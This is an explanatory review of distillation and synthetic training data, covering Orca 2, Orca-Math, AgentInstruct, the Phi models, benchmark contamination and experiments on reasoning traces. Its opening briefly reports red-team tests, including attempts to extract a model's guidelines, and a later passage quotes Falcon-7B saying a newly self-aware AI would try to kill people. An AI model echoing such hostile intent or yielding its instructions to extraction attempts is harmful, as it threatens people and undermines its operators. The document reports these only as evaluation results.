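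In another test, one language model played a user trying to draw out harmful text and a second judged the result. Orca 2 produced violent content in 13.5% of cases, against 0.2% for LLaMA-2-Chat of the same size. The researchers found that Orca 2 often argued against a violent position where LLaMA-2-Chat refused to discuss it, and the measure penalised arguing. Attempts to trick the model into revealing its guidelines succeeded 24% of the time with Orca 2, compared with 70% with LLaMA-2-Chat.

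The researchers also warn that Orca 2's ability probably depends heavily on its training data, and that it gains less from worked examples than larger models do. The training data contained no conversations, and Orca 2's MT-Bench score fell from 6.69 on the first question to 5.60 on the follow-up.

### Orca-Math: practice as well as demonstrations

Earlier student models were trained only on the teacher's outputs. *Orca-Math* (Mitra, Khanpour and colleagues, 2024) had a student practise solving problems as well. Its training set started with about 36,000 word problems from existing datasets, and language-model agents with fixed roles wrote more. One agent made new problems by changing which number was unknown. For example, if a problem gives Weng's wage of $12 an hour and asks what she earns for 50 minutes of babysitting, the new version can give her earnings of $10 and ask how long she worked.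 This produced 120,000 problems. A "Suggester" then proposed ways to make problems harder and an "Editor" rewrote them, which added 37,000. Another collection supplied 6,000, bringing the total to 200,000, all with solutions by GPT-4-Turbo.

The researchers first trained the student, Mistral-7B, on these solutions. The student then wrote four solutions to every problem, and GPT-4 checked whether each reached the teacher's answer. The researchers used the results to make right solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely, mainly with KTO, which needs only a right-or-wrong label for each solution. They then repeated the process with the improved student.

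| Training | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None (majority vote of eight attempts) | 52.2 |
| Teacher's solutions, one pass | 79.9 |
| Teacher's solutions, two passes | 81.5 |
| Teacher's solutions, three passes | 80.4 |
| One pass, then one round of practice | 85.1 |
| One pass, then two rounds of practice | 86.9 |

The teacher's solutions account for about 29 points of the gain and practice for a little over five. Richer text contributed little to the practice gain, because the feedback only marked solutions as right or wrong. When the researchers used only the teacher's solutions as good examples, the score after one round of practice was 2.3 points lower. So the student gained something from its own correct solutions that the teacher's didn't provide, which gives some support to Orca 2's premise.

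The 29 points are harder to divide. Earlier experiments, in which answer-only training did badly at arithmetic, make it likely that the written steps mattered a great deal. But the student also saw 200,000 relevant problems, many derived from GSM8K's own training set, and Mitra and colleagues did not train a student on the same problems with bare answers. (They checked for leaked test questions and found only eight of 1,319 with a close match in vocabulary.)

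Again, the share of the gap closed depends on which score is used for GPT-4, the teacher. The Orca-Math paper lists 97.0 for GPT-4, which wrote code to solve the problems, and against that score the student closed 77% of the gap. In Orca 2's tests, GPT-4 scored 85.5, which is lower than Orca-Math's score.

### AgentInstruct: agents that write the lessons

*AgentInstruct* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2024) extended the use of agents to 17 skills, including reading comprehension, coding and working with software tools. Its agents started from raw documents and code instead of existing questions. In one example, an agent turned a web page about uric acid into a short argument that high levels may raise the risk of heart disease. Another wrote a multiple-choice question asking which fact would most strengthen the argument. A Suggester proposed a more tempting wrong option, and an Editor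 rewrote two of the five choices.

The Editor kept the most plausible answer, that many heart patients have high uric acid, and made the alternatives harder to dismiss. One new option describes a trial in which drugs that lower uric acid did not reduce heart disease. It sounds relevant but counts against the argument, so a student has to work out whether the evidence supports or weakens the argument. The researchers acknowledge that such synthetic data may contain inaccuracies and that its quality needs more study.

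The agents produced about 22 million pairs of prompts and responses. The researchers added 3.8 million from the earlier Orca datasets and public sources, and trained Mistral-7B on everything to make Orca-3. They advertise a 54% relative improvement on GSM8K over Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, which is a rise of 29 points. Orca-2.5 is a fairer comparison because the researchers trained it from the same base model on just the 3.8 million older pairs, and it already scored 20 points above Mistral's instruction-tuned model.

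| Test | Orca-2.5 | Orca-3 | GPT-4 | Share of Orca-2.5's gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 42.7 | 56.8 | 62.0 | 73% |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 83.1 | 86.9 | 70% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 48.6 | 61.8 | 76.1 | 48% |
| AlpacaEval (judged chat) | 13.5 | 24.8 | 55.0 | 27% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 45.3 | 49.5 | 79.3 | 12% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.7 | 28.1 | 33.9 | 7% |

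These are large gains on the first three tests, but richer text is only one possible cause. Orca-3 had nearly seven times as much data as Orca-2.5, and much of what was new was in the questions, which included new kinds of task, rather than in the responses. The data also included, by design, practice in following formats. Orca-Math did better on mathematics with a smaller, more specialised dataset of 200,000 problems, scoring 86.9 on GSM8K.

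Orca-3 scored 70.0 on MMLU, and GPT-4 scored 67.1. This is weak evidence that the student outperformed its teacher, because GPT-4 had scored 80.6 on the same benchmark in Orca 2's tests.

Orca-3's gains were most striking when the prompt supplied the facts. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, it scored 58.2 when given relevant documents, even though its training data for this skill was created from non-medical documents. Orca-3 scored 27.8 without the documents, and Orca-2.5 scored 19.0 with them. On GPQA, where the model had to rely on what it already knew, the 22 million extra pairs added less than half a point.

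## The case for textbook-style data: the Phi models

Microsoft had used textbook-style training data before AgentInstruct's agents wrote lessons for Orca-3. In June 2023, the month the first Orca appeared, a separate Microsoft team released phi-1, a model that writes short Python functions. The team trained phi-1 from scratch on text chosen or written to resemble a good textbook, whereas Orca was an already trained LLaMA model fine-tuned on its teachers' explanations.

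Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, report that phi-1, with 1.3 billion parameters, solved 50.6% of the programming tasks in HumanEval. OpenAI had reported 47% for GPT-3.5, which wrote part of phi-1's training text. StarCoder, an open model with twelve times as many parameters and a trillion tokens of training data, scored 33.6%. Because phi-1 started from random weights, it has no base model in the usual sense, so the share of the gap to its teacher that it closed means little. The useful comparison is with a model of the same size trained on ordinary text.

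### The recipe for phi-1

Gunasekar and colleagues think most code on the web is poor teaching material. Files depend on other files that the reader can't see, many only set constants or arrange buttons, and the interesting logic is often inside long, undocumented functions.

The researchers began with more than 35 million Python files and Stack Overflow pages, totaling about 35 billion tokens. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 of these for their educational value to a student learning basic coding. The researchers used GPT-4 only for these ratings, not to write any of the training text. They then trained a small classifier on the ratings and used it to filter the remaining files, which left about 6 billion tokens. In the paper's examples, the filter accepted a few short functions that measure the distance between sets of points and rejected the opening of a text-editor plugin, which sets up a dozen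 internal variables and computes nothing.

GPT-3.5 then wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks. Making them varied was difficult because a language model repeatedly asked for a coding textbook keeps returning to the same common topics, even if the wording of the request changes a little. The researchers adapted a technique from TinyStories, a collection of synthetic short stories in which each prompt included a few randomly chosen words that the story had to use. For the textbooks, they varied the topic and the intended audience.

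One of these lessons explains that a matrix is singular if its determinant is zero, gives a function that tests for this, and tries it on a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), whose determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 0. The function checks whether the computed determinant is exactly zero, which a careful programmer would avoid because rounding errors often leave a tiny remainder. Gunasekar and colleagues concede that GPT-3.5's text had a high error rate and expect that GPT-4 would have written better data.

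Finally, GPT-3.5 wrote about 880,000 exercises, totaling 180 million tokens. The researchers varied these by constraining the functions' names. One exercise has a function called `valid_guessing_letters`, a description of what it should return for a word-guessing game, and then the code. HumanEval's tasks have the same form, a description followed by a function to complete.

The student made about eight passes over the filtered code and the textbooks, which took less than four days on eight GPUs. Fine-tuning on the exercises took another seven hours.

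### What each ingredient added

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so it helps to convert the percentages into the number of problems solved. The team also trained a 350-million-parameter student and reports more of the intermediate steps for it.

| Student | Training text | HumanEval | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | Unfiltered code | 12.19% | 20 |
| 350M | Filtered code | 17.68% | 29 |
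| 350M | Filtered code and textbooks | 20.12% | 33 |
| 350M | The same, then exercises | 45% | about 74 |
| 1.3B | Filtered code and textbooks | 29% | about 48 |
| 1.3B | The same, then exercises | 50.6% | 83 |

The student trained on filtered code solved nine more problems than the one trained on unfiltered code, even though the latter had trained for more than twice as many steps. Adding the textbooks of the paper's title raised the total by four. The largest gain for both the smaller and larger students came from brief training on exercises in the format of the test, which added about 41 problems for the smaller student and 35 for the larger one. In that respect, the training resembles the narrow imitation that had worked for Gudibande and colleagues a month earlier.

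The exercises taught phi-1 more than a format. They use only basic Python libraries, yet fine-tuning on them also made the model better at using others. When the researchers asked for a small Pygame program with a moving ball that jumps to a fixed spot when the user presses the space bar, phi-1 called the library's functions correctly. Before fine-tuning, the same model made some of the right calls but didn't follow the logic of the request. Gunasekar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helped the model reorganise what it had learned in pretraining, and Yu and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about long mathematics solutions. The evidence for phi-1 is a handful of chosen examples, and the researchers did not measure how often the improvement occurred.

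### From code to common sense

Later in 2023, much of the same team applied the method to everyday knowledge in *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023). To train phi-1.5, they carefully chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text on science, daily activities and how other people think. They included samples of web text in the prompts to make the generated text more varied. Phi-1.5 had the same size and design as phi-1, and its only training text not generated by a language model was phi-1's 6 billion tokens of filtered code.

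They also trained two variants to find out what web text contributes. One was trained only on filtered web text and code, and the other on a mixture of web text, phi-1's data and the new lessons.

| Test | Filtered web only | Synthetic lessons (phi-1.5) | Both | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 | 69.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 32.9 | 44.4 | 44.9 | 43.4 |
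| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 57.1 |
| MMLU | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 45.3 |
| HumanEval | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 | 12.8 |
| GSM8K | under 3 | 40.2 | 44.6 | 14.6 |

The synthetic lessons brought phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, level with a model five times larger on common sense and school science. They made no difference on HellaSwag, which Li and colleagues suggest depends more on memorised knowledge. Phi-1.5 also stayed well behind Llama 2 on MMLU, another test that requires a good deal of knowledge.

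The last two rows are harder to interpret. The web-only student wasn't trained on phi-1's exercises, which explains much of the difference on HumanEval. On GSM8K the Phi models wrote programs to solve the problems, so they avoided the arithmetic mistakes that had lowered the score of Magister and colleagues' student. The student that used both kinds of text trained for 300 billion tokens, twice as many as phi-1.5, so its lead doesn't show how much the web text helped.

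Training on textbook-style data also affected the tone of phi-1.5's responses. Li and colleagues prompted several models to continue a sentence about the first thing an AI would do on becoming self-aware. Falcon-7B, trained on web text, wrote that it would try to kill all of them. phi-1.5 wrote that it would try to understand the motives behind its instructions, then briefly explained theory of mind. On 86 prompts meant to provoke harmful text, phi-1.5 failed 34 times, compared with 54 for Llama 2 7B and 50 for Falcon.

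### How phi-4 passed its teacher

Later Phi models combined textbook-style data with other sources. Phi-3, released in 2024, was trained in two phases. The first contained most of the tokens and was largely filtered web text, while synthetic text dominated only the second. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, followed in December 2024. According to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), it was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, of which 40% were synthetic, 15% were web pages rewritten by a language model, 15% were filtered web text, and the rest were code, books and papers. Pretraining made nearly 14 passes through the synthetic data.

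The Phi researchers favor synthetic text partly because it is easier for a student model to follow. A person writing up a mathematics problem may put the answer first, after working it out elsewhere. A student that predicts one token at a time then has to produce the answer before any of the working. In text from a language model, each token is predictable from those before it, because that is how the model generated it. A fact that appears only in forum posts may also be hard for a student to recall in a chat, so rewriting it in a chat model's style makes it easier to recall.

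Abdin and colleagues say that earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4, while phi-4 "substantially surpasses its teacher model" on science and mathematics questions. The teacher in their comparison is GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4.

| Test | phi-3 14B | phi-4 after fine-tuning | phi-4, final | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.2 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 44.6 | 77.1 | 80.4 | 74.6 |
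| MMLU | 77.9 | 82.8 | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| HumanEval | 67.8 | 79.5 | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 57.9 | 66.2 | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 7.6 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 39.4 |

A student that copied single answers from its teacher would inherit the teacher's mistakes. The Phi team had several ways to remove them. For questions collected from websites and forums, a model answered each one many times and the researchers kept the commonest answer. If the model is right with probability $p$ on a given question and makes $n$ independent attempts, with $n$ odd, the chance that most of them are right is

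$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If the teacher gets a question right 60% of the time, a majority vote over nine attempts is right 73% of the time, so the student trains on better answers than the teacher usually gives. Voting doesn't help when the teacher keeps making the same mistake, and it lowers accuracy if the teacher is right less than half the time and its wrong answers agree. The team discarded questions as too easy if every attempt agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the attempts were entirely inconsistent.

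Other steps brought in information from outside the teacher. The researchers ran synthetic code against tests. They also had a model write instructions for existing code, and the student learned to produce the original code as the answer. A model extracted chains of reasoning from books and scientific papers and turned them into questions. In all these cases the teacher is partly reworking other people's knowledge, so the student isn't necessarily limited to the teacher's level.

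Even so, phi-4 was behind GPT-4o on GPQA after supervised fine-tuning, by 47.3 to 50.6. It passed its teacher only after preference training, which makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. Either of the two rounds alone was enough to put it ahead. In the first, the researchers looked for "pivotal tokens", single tokens after which phi-4's chance of reaching the right answer changes sharply. They estimated that chance by having the model finish the solution many times from each point and checking the answers. In one equation, multiplying both sides by the denominators one at a time and cross-multiplying are both valid, but phi-4 was more likely to succeed if it cross-multiplied, so they trained it to prefer that. A teacher's solution can't supply this information because it depends on how the student itself tends to continue. Phi-4 was still learning from its teacher in the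 second round, in which GPT-4o judged pairs of answers and wrote some of them.

### Facts that a textbook leaves out

On SimpleQA, phi-4 scored 3.0, less than half of phi-3's score and far below GPT-4o's. One question in the benchmark is how many more votes Freeman Freeman-Thomas won than George Sandys in the 1906 Bodmin by-election.

Abdin and colleagues reply that the score penalizes a model for admitting what it doesn't know. They had trained phi-4 to decline questions it probably couldn't answer. In their example, a model that always guesses and is right 6% of the time scores 6, while one that answers 6% of the questions, gets half of those right and declines the rest scores about 5.6, though most users would prefer it. This is a reasonable explanation for why phi-4 scored below phi-3. But most of the gap with GPT-4o exists because small models hold fewer facts. Neither the refusals nor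 the textbook-style data can account for it, since Qwen 2.5 scored only 5.4 with the same number of parameters.

The team ran a better test of the data's effect by training a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone and comparing it with phi-3. The model scored 12.1 points higher than phi-3 on HumanEval and 4.9 higher on MATH, but 14.8 lower on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, the deficit on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points and the lead on MATH grew to 8.1. The team had also found that models trained only on synthetic data hallucinated more. A student model has to see a fact somewhere to learn it, and textbooks rarely include obscure ones.

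Because of this finding, the team put more web text back. Two mixtures with little or no ordinary web text did slightly better on average, but the researchers gave up some of that performance in the final recipe to improve recall. Mathematics and science still tended to dominate, because the classifiers that picked out high-quality web pages strongly favoured scientific keywords. The team had to build a separate pipeline for history, travel and the arts.

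### Were the tests in the training data?

Benchmark contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into the training text, so that a student model can score well by remembering the answers. A team that writes its own exercises faces a subtler version of the problem, because its exercises may come to resemble the tests even if no questions are copied.

Gunasekar and colleagues searched for runs of 13 words shared between the exercises and HumanEval and found four matches, all false alarms. They then removed exercises whose code was similar to HumanEval's and retrained phi-1. Under their strictest definition of a close match, the results were as follows.

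| HumanEval problems | Number | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained without close matches | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a close match in the exercises | 71 | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| Without one | 93 | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All | 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

phi-1's entire lead over StarCoder came from problems that resembled its exercises. On the rest it was slightly behind. But removing the matches left its overall score unchanged, so it was not simply reciting them. Under the loosest definition, which removed 354,000 exercises, phi-1 fell to 45.1%. The researchers describe it as still ahead of StarCoder "by a large margin". The margin was six problems, down from 15.

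Gunasekar et al. also had coworkers who had never seen the exercises write 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. They say that phi-1 again scored significantly higher than StarCoder, but their table gives 52% for phi-1 and 51% for StarCoder. The smaller Phi model, which had beaten StarCoder by 11 points on HumanEval, trailed it by six. GPT-4 gave partial credit, which may have narrowed the differences. Matching a model twelve times larger is still a very good result, but on HumanEval phi-1 had clearly beaten StarCoder.

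The best-known outside check concerns school mathematics. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K without using language models. They called the set GSM1k and kept it private. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one identified the new one 22% of the time, barely better than guessing. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

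Leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did about as well on the new problems as on the old. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new ones in almost every size and release, and Phi-2 lost six points. Across all models, those that gave higher probability to GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), which suggests that some had partly memorised the test.

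The score was inflated by six points, which is far too little to account for the Phi models' performance. Phi-2 still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even the most overfitted models had learned elementary reasoning. The drop also doesn't prove that test questions leaked into the training data. A student model trained on problems patterned after GSM8K would become especially good at problems phrased in the same way, and that skill would only partly carry over to new ones.

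Synthetic data can also contain test questions that a simple filter misses. Abdin and colleagues give an example from the 200,000 problems of Orca-Math. In an AGIEval question, the average weight of ten oarsmen rises by 1.8 kg when a new man replaces one who weighs 53 kg, and the task is to find the new man's weight. The Orca-Math version gives his weight as 71 kg, and the task is to find the number of oarsmen. A student model that memorised this version would have the answer to the test question. Their filter caught the overlap because the two questions share a run of 13 words, but they admit that such filters miss thoroughly reworded test questions.

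The researchers therefore tested phi-4 on the AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics competitions, which American schools held in November 2024, after the training data had been collected. They had fixed the training settings before they ran phi-4 on the 78 questions. They report that it outscored models of similar size and some much larger ones. The three final candidates for release all averaged above 89 out of 150, or nearly 15 correct answers out of 25. This is strong evidence that phi-4's score on MATH reflects real skill at competition mathematics. It is not evidence about phi-4's score on GPQA, the other test on which it outscored its teacher, though GPQA's questions were written so that they would not appear on the web. QwQ, an early reasoning model more than twice the size of phi-4, averaged 124.5 on the same competitions by writing about four times as much text, and Microsoft later trained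 phi-4-reasoning to work in a similar way.

### Textbooks against web text at matched budgets

Microsoft's comparisons usually changed several things at once. Since 2025, other teams have trained student models on equal amounts of textbook-style text, rewritten web pages and natural text. Their results support using textbook-style text as part of the pretraining data, but not as a substitute for web text. They also suggest that exercises and clear structure help more than textbook prose does.

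The largest of these studies comes from Meta. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote textbook chapters from keywords found in web pages. It also rewrote web pages in clear, formal prose or as questions and answers. The measure was the student's loss $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ on held-out text of many kinds. For a student of fixed size, they modelled it as

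$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and $B$ and $\beta$ describe how fast the rest disappears. Curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion to within half a percent.

Students trained only on textbooks did clearly worse than those trained only on web text. A mix of one-third textbooks and two-thirds web text overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two-thirds textbooks did not. For small students on small training budgets, the best share of textbooks was often under 5%. Rewritten web pages were much more useful. On large budgets, a student trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds natural text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to reach the same loss as one trained on natural text alone.

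Held-out loss is a hard test for a model trained on textbook-style data, because much of the held-out text looks nothing like a textbook. Such a model will predict online writing poorly, even if it reasons well. The Phi team claimed gains on benchmarks, so benchmarks are the fairer measure.

*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) tested Cosmopedia, an open imitation of the Phi data containing textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the open model Mixtral. A 1-billion-parameter student trained on half web text and half Cosmopedia scored about 47% across 14 benchmarks. It scored 45.5% when trained on the same amount of web text twice, and 46.2% when all of the web text was new. Cosmopedia therefore helped a little, but plain summaries of the web text, written by a smaller model from a three-sentence prompt, also scored about 47%. This suggests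 that much of the value of textbook-style data probably comes from packing more information into each token. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, also tested its own product, BeyondWeb, which rewrites web pages in various formats. BeyondWeb scored 50.4%, though it started from better web pages, so part of its lead may come from the source.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared many more kinds of text at Hugging Face, which also made Cosmopedia. Each student model had 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on 21 billion tokens. In the rows marked "half rewritten", half the training text was rewritten by a 1-billion-parameter model, and the other half was natural web text that a classifier had rated highly for educational value.

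| Training text | Average over 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Web text with a low educational rating | 8.8 |
| Cosmopedia | 10.3 |
| Web text with a high educational rating | 11.8 |
| Half rewritten as textbook-style passages | 11.8 |
| DCLM, a well-filtered web collection | 13.8 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half rewritten as questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Half rewritten as mathematics problems with solutions | 15.3 |

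The first and third rows support phi-1's filter, since text rated highly for educational value beat text with a low rating by three points. But DCLM was better still, so the rating misses something. Textbook-style passages added nothing to the web text they came from, while tutorials, questions and worked problems added between 2.5 and 3.5 points. The same pattern appeared in phi-1, where the textbooks were worth four problems and the exercises at least 35. (The mathematics problems had some advantage here, because GSM8K on its own makes up one of the six categories in the average.)

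Niklaus and colleagues also varied the model that did the rewriting. The student scored 15.3 when trained on mathematics problems written by the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and 14.8 when they were written by the 27-billion-parameter version. Students of other sizes showed no consistent benefit from a larger rewriting model. Kang and colleagues found that web pages rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter model were no more useful than those rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter one. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that textbook data is a form of distillation. If a rewriting model smaller than the student works as well as a far stronger one, the student can't be gaining much from the stronger model's ability, and must instead be gaining from the source text and the form it is rewritten in.

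None of these teams could test Microsoft's own textbooks. Gunasekar and colleagues withheld parts of their method for commercial reasons. The open versions come from weaker models and lack the voting, code tests and rounds of revision used for phi-4. Cosmopedia's poor results are therefore weaker evidence against Microsoft's data than against the general idea that any textbook-like text will do.

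Cosmopedia has also become an easy baseline to beat. Vitabile and colleagues, at the company Tether, built their corpus from multiple-choice questions. When a small student model answered wrongly, a teacher model explained the mistake. When the student answered correctly, the teacher explained why each option was right or wrong. A model trained from scratch on these option-by-option explanations scored 30.3% on the science subjects in MMLU, against 20.4% for one trained on the same number of tokens from Cosmopedia. Random guessing would score 25%. The Cosmopedia model gave a recognisable answer only 73% of the time, compared with 99% for the other. Counting only recognisable answers, the Cosmopedia model scored roughly 28% and the other 30%, so most of the advantage on this test came from answering multiple-choice questions in a recognisable form.

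The most favourable result for textbooks comes from *Beyond Rephrasing* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent paper. The team generated 686,000 textbooks. For each of about 15,000 subjects, their system retrieved passages from a large collection of text, grouped them by theme, planned a table of contents and wrote each section from about ten source extracts. Like the phi-1 team, they varied the style and the audience, which ranged from high-school pupils to researchers. In a mid-training run of 200 billion tokens, they replaced the ordinary books, which made up 8% of the data, with one of several alternatives.

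| Text in the book portion | Average over 28 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Synthetic textbooks, kept whole | 55.90 |
| The same textbooks, cut into separate sections | 54.88 |
| Sections from different textbooks joined together | 54.89 |
| Source documents rewritten one by one | 54.73 |
| Ordinary books | 54.81 |

A model trained with whole textbooks scored 1.09 points higher than one trained with ordinary books, although only a twelfth of the training text differed. Cutting the same textbooks into sections removed the gain, so it depended on keeping related material together and in order. Whole textbooks also improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 1.51 points. However, Tao and colleagues trained each model only once, and more than half of the gain came from three of the 28 benchmarks. The score on one of these, GSM8K, rose by 5.5 points while the score on a multilingual test of school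 mathematics fell slightly, so chance may have contributed.

The gains also followed the pattern the Phi team's experience would predict. Compared with ordinary books, the textbooks raised scores by 1.86 points in science and mathematics and 1.49 in reasoning, but by only 0.43 in knowledge.

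## Does the student learn the reasoning in the trace?

The textbook experiments suggest that a student can gain from the form of its training text even when a weak model wrote it. The same may be true of rationales and reasoning traces. Students trained on them often answer more questions correctly, but that doesn't show that they have learned to reason as the text does. To test this, researchers have scrambled the reasoning steps in the training data, or filled them with mistakes, and left the answers unchanged. If a student trained on the damaged text does just as well, it can't have depended on the logic of the steps.

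### Scrambled rationales

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, had the 7-billion-parameter Mistral write rationales for three sets of multiple-choice questions. They placed each rationale either before or after the answer, then repeated the training with its words shuffled. None of the students had more than about 2 billion parameters. These are their scores on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%:

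| Training text | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.6 | 72.2 | 71.1 |

Rationales helped most when they came after the answer, and in that position the order of their words hardly mattered. The training loss shows why placement makes such a difference. For a question $x$, a rationale $r$ and an answer $y$, it splits in one of two ways:

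$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale first}} = -\log P_S(r \mid x) - \log P_S(y \mid x, r)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer first}} = -\log P_S(y \mid x) - \log P_S(r \mid x, y)$$

A student trained to give the answer before the rationale predicts the answer from the question alone, and at test time it can stop there, as in Hsieh and colleagues' two-task design. A student trained to write the rationale first must also write one at test time and base its answer on it, even if it has learned to write rationales of jumbled words.

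The student still learned something from the scrambled text. Wadhwa and colleagues measured how strongly each token of a rationale influenced the answer and kept only the top 15, out of an average of 36. Placed after the answer, these tokens worked as well as the full rationales, raising GPT-2 to 71.3%. Fifteen words that resembled the answer in meaning added almost nothing (63.8%). For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster, the selected tokens include "strength", "throw" and "faster". A student that learns to produce these after the question presumably comes to associate bodybuilders with strength and strength with fast throws, which is enough to answer the question but is hardly a chain of reasoning.

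The experiment is a weak test of reasoning before answering, though. The teacher was given the correct answer before it wrote each rationale, and its rationale for the baseball question opens with "The answer is B because". A student that copies this pattern gives its answer before any reasoning, even when the rationale comes first. Formatting failures also explain part of the collapse after shuffling. On QuaRel, the two-option dataset that includes the baseball question, Gemma-2B fell to 20.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must often have given no usable answer.

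Larger models can benefit from reasoning after the answer too. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) trained models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters to justify answers already given. The training loss excluded the answers. Accuracy improved in 91% of their tests. Telling models to answer first and justify afterwards, without this training, helped in 85%, though often only slightly. With that instruction, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 19.8% to 28.7% on a mathematics competition for younger pupils, but only from 34.3% to 35.8% on GSM8K.

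### Wrong working, right answers

A shuffled rationale still contains the right words. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) instead trained student models on fluent but incorrect reasoning traces. In one example, a passage lists a man's jobs and their dates, and the question asks who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct trace names the relation between the two periods ("during") and cites his job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace names a different relation and cites an irrelevant job, but both traces end with the correct answer, the museum.

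| Test | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (overlapping dates) | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO (web searches) | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| bAbI (simple stories) | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |

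Training on wrong traces worked better than training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and worse in the other four, including the one with the largest student. Training on answers alone worked better than training on correct traces in five. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that a correct trace does not reliably accompany a correct answer.

That is fair for these tasks, but the students could usually find the answer directly in the passage, so they had little need for intermediate reasoning. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The researchers tested whether correct traces and correct answers occur independently, but only in students trained on wrong traces, which had always seen right answers paired with wrong reasoning. Failing to detect a link in those students doesn't show that none exists. It is also unclear how wrong the students' traces were. On CoTemp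 QA, students trained to cite irrelevant facts still cited the right ones 57% to 75% of the time, so either the scoring was lenient or the students partly ignored the traces they were trained on.

The same team compared four kinds of trace on CoTemp QA: DeepSeek-R1's traces, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of them, GPT-4o-mini's explanations of them, and the short correct traces built by rule. R1's traces gave the best accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B, while the rule-built traces gave the worst. A hundred readers, 25 for each kind of trace, then rated five examples on a five-point scale.

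| Trace | Helped the reader understand the answer | Easy to follow | Mentally demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's own | 3.31 | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries | 4.53 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations | 4.29 | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Built by rule | 4.86 | 4.84 | 2.31 |

Students learned least from the traces that readers liked best. The experiment did not separate length from content, so R1's long traces may simply have trained students to do more work before answering. Either way, a developer can't judge how useful a trace will be for training by how clear it seems to a person.

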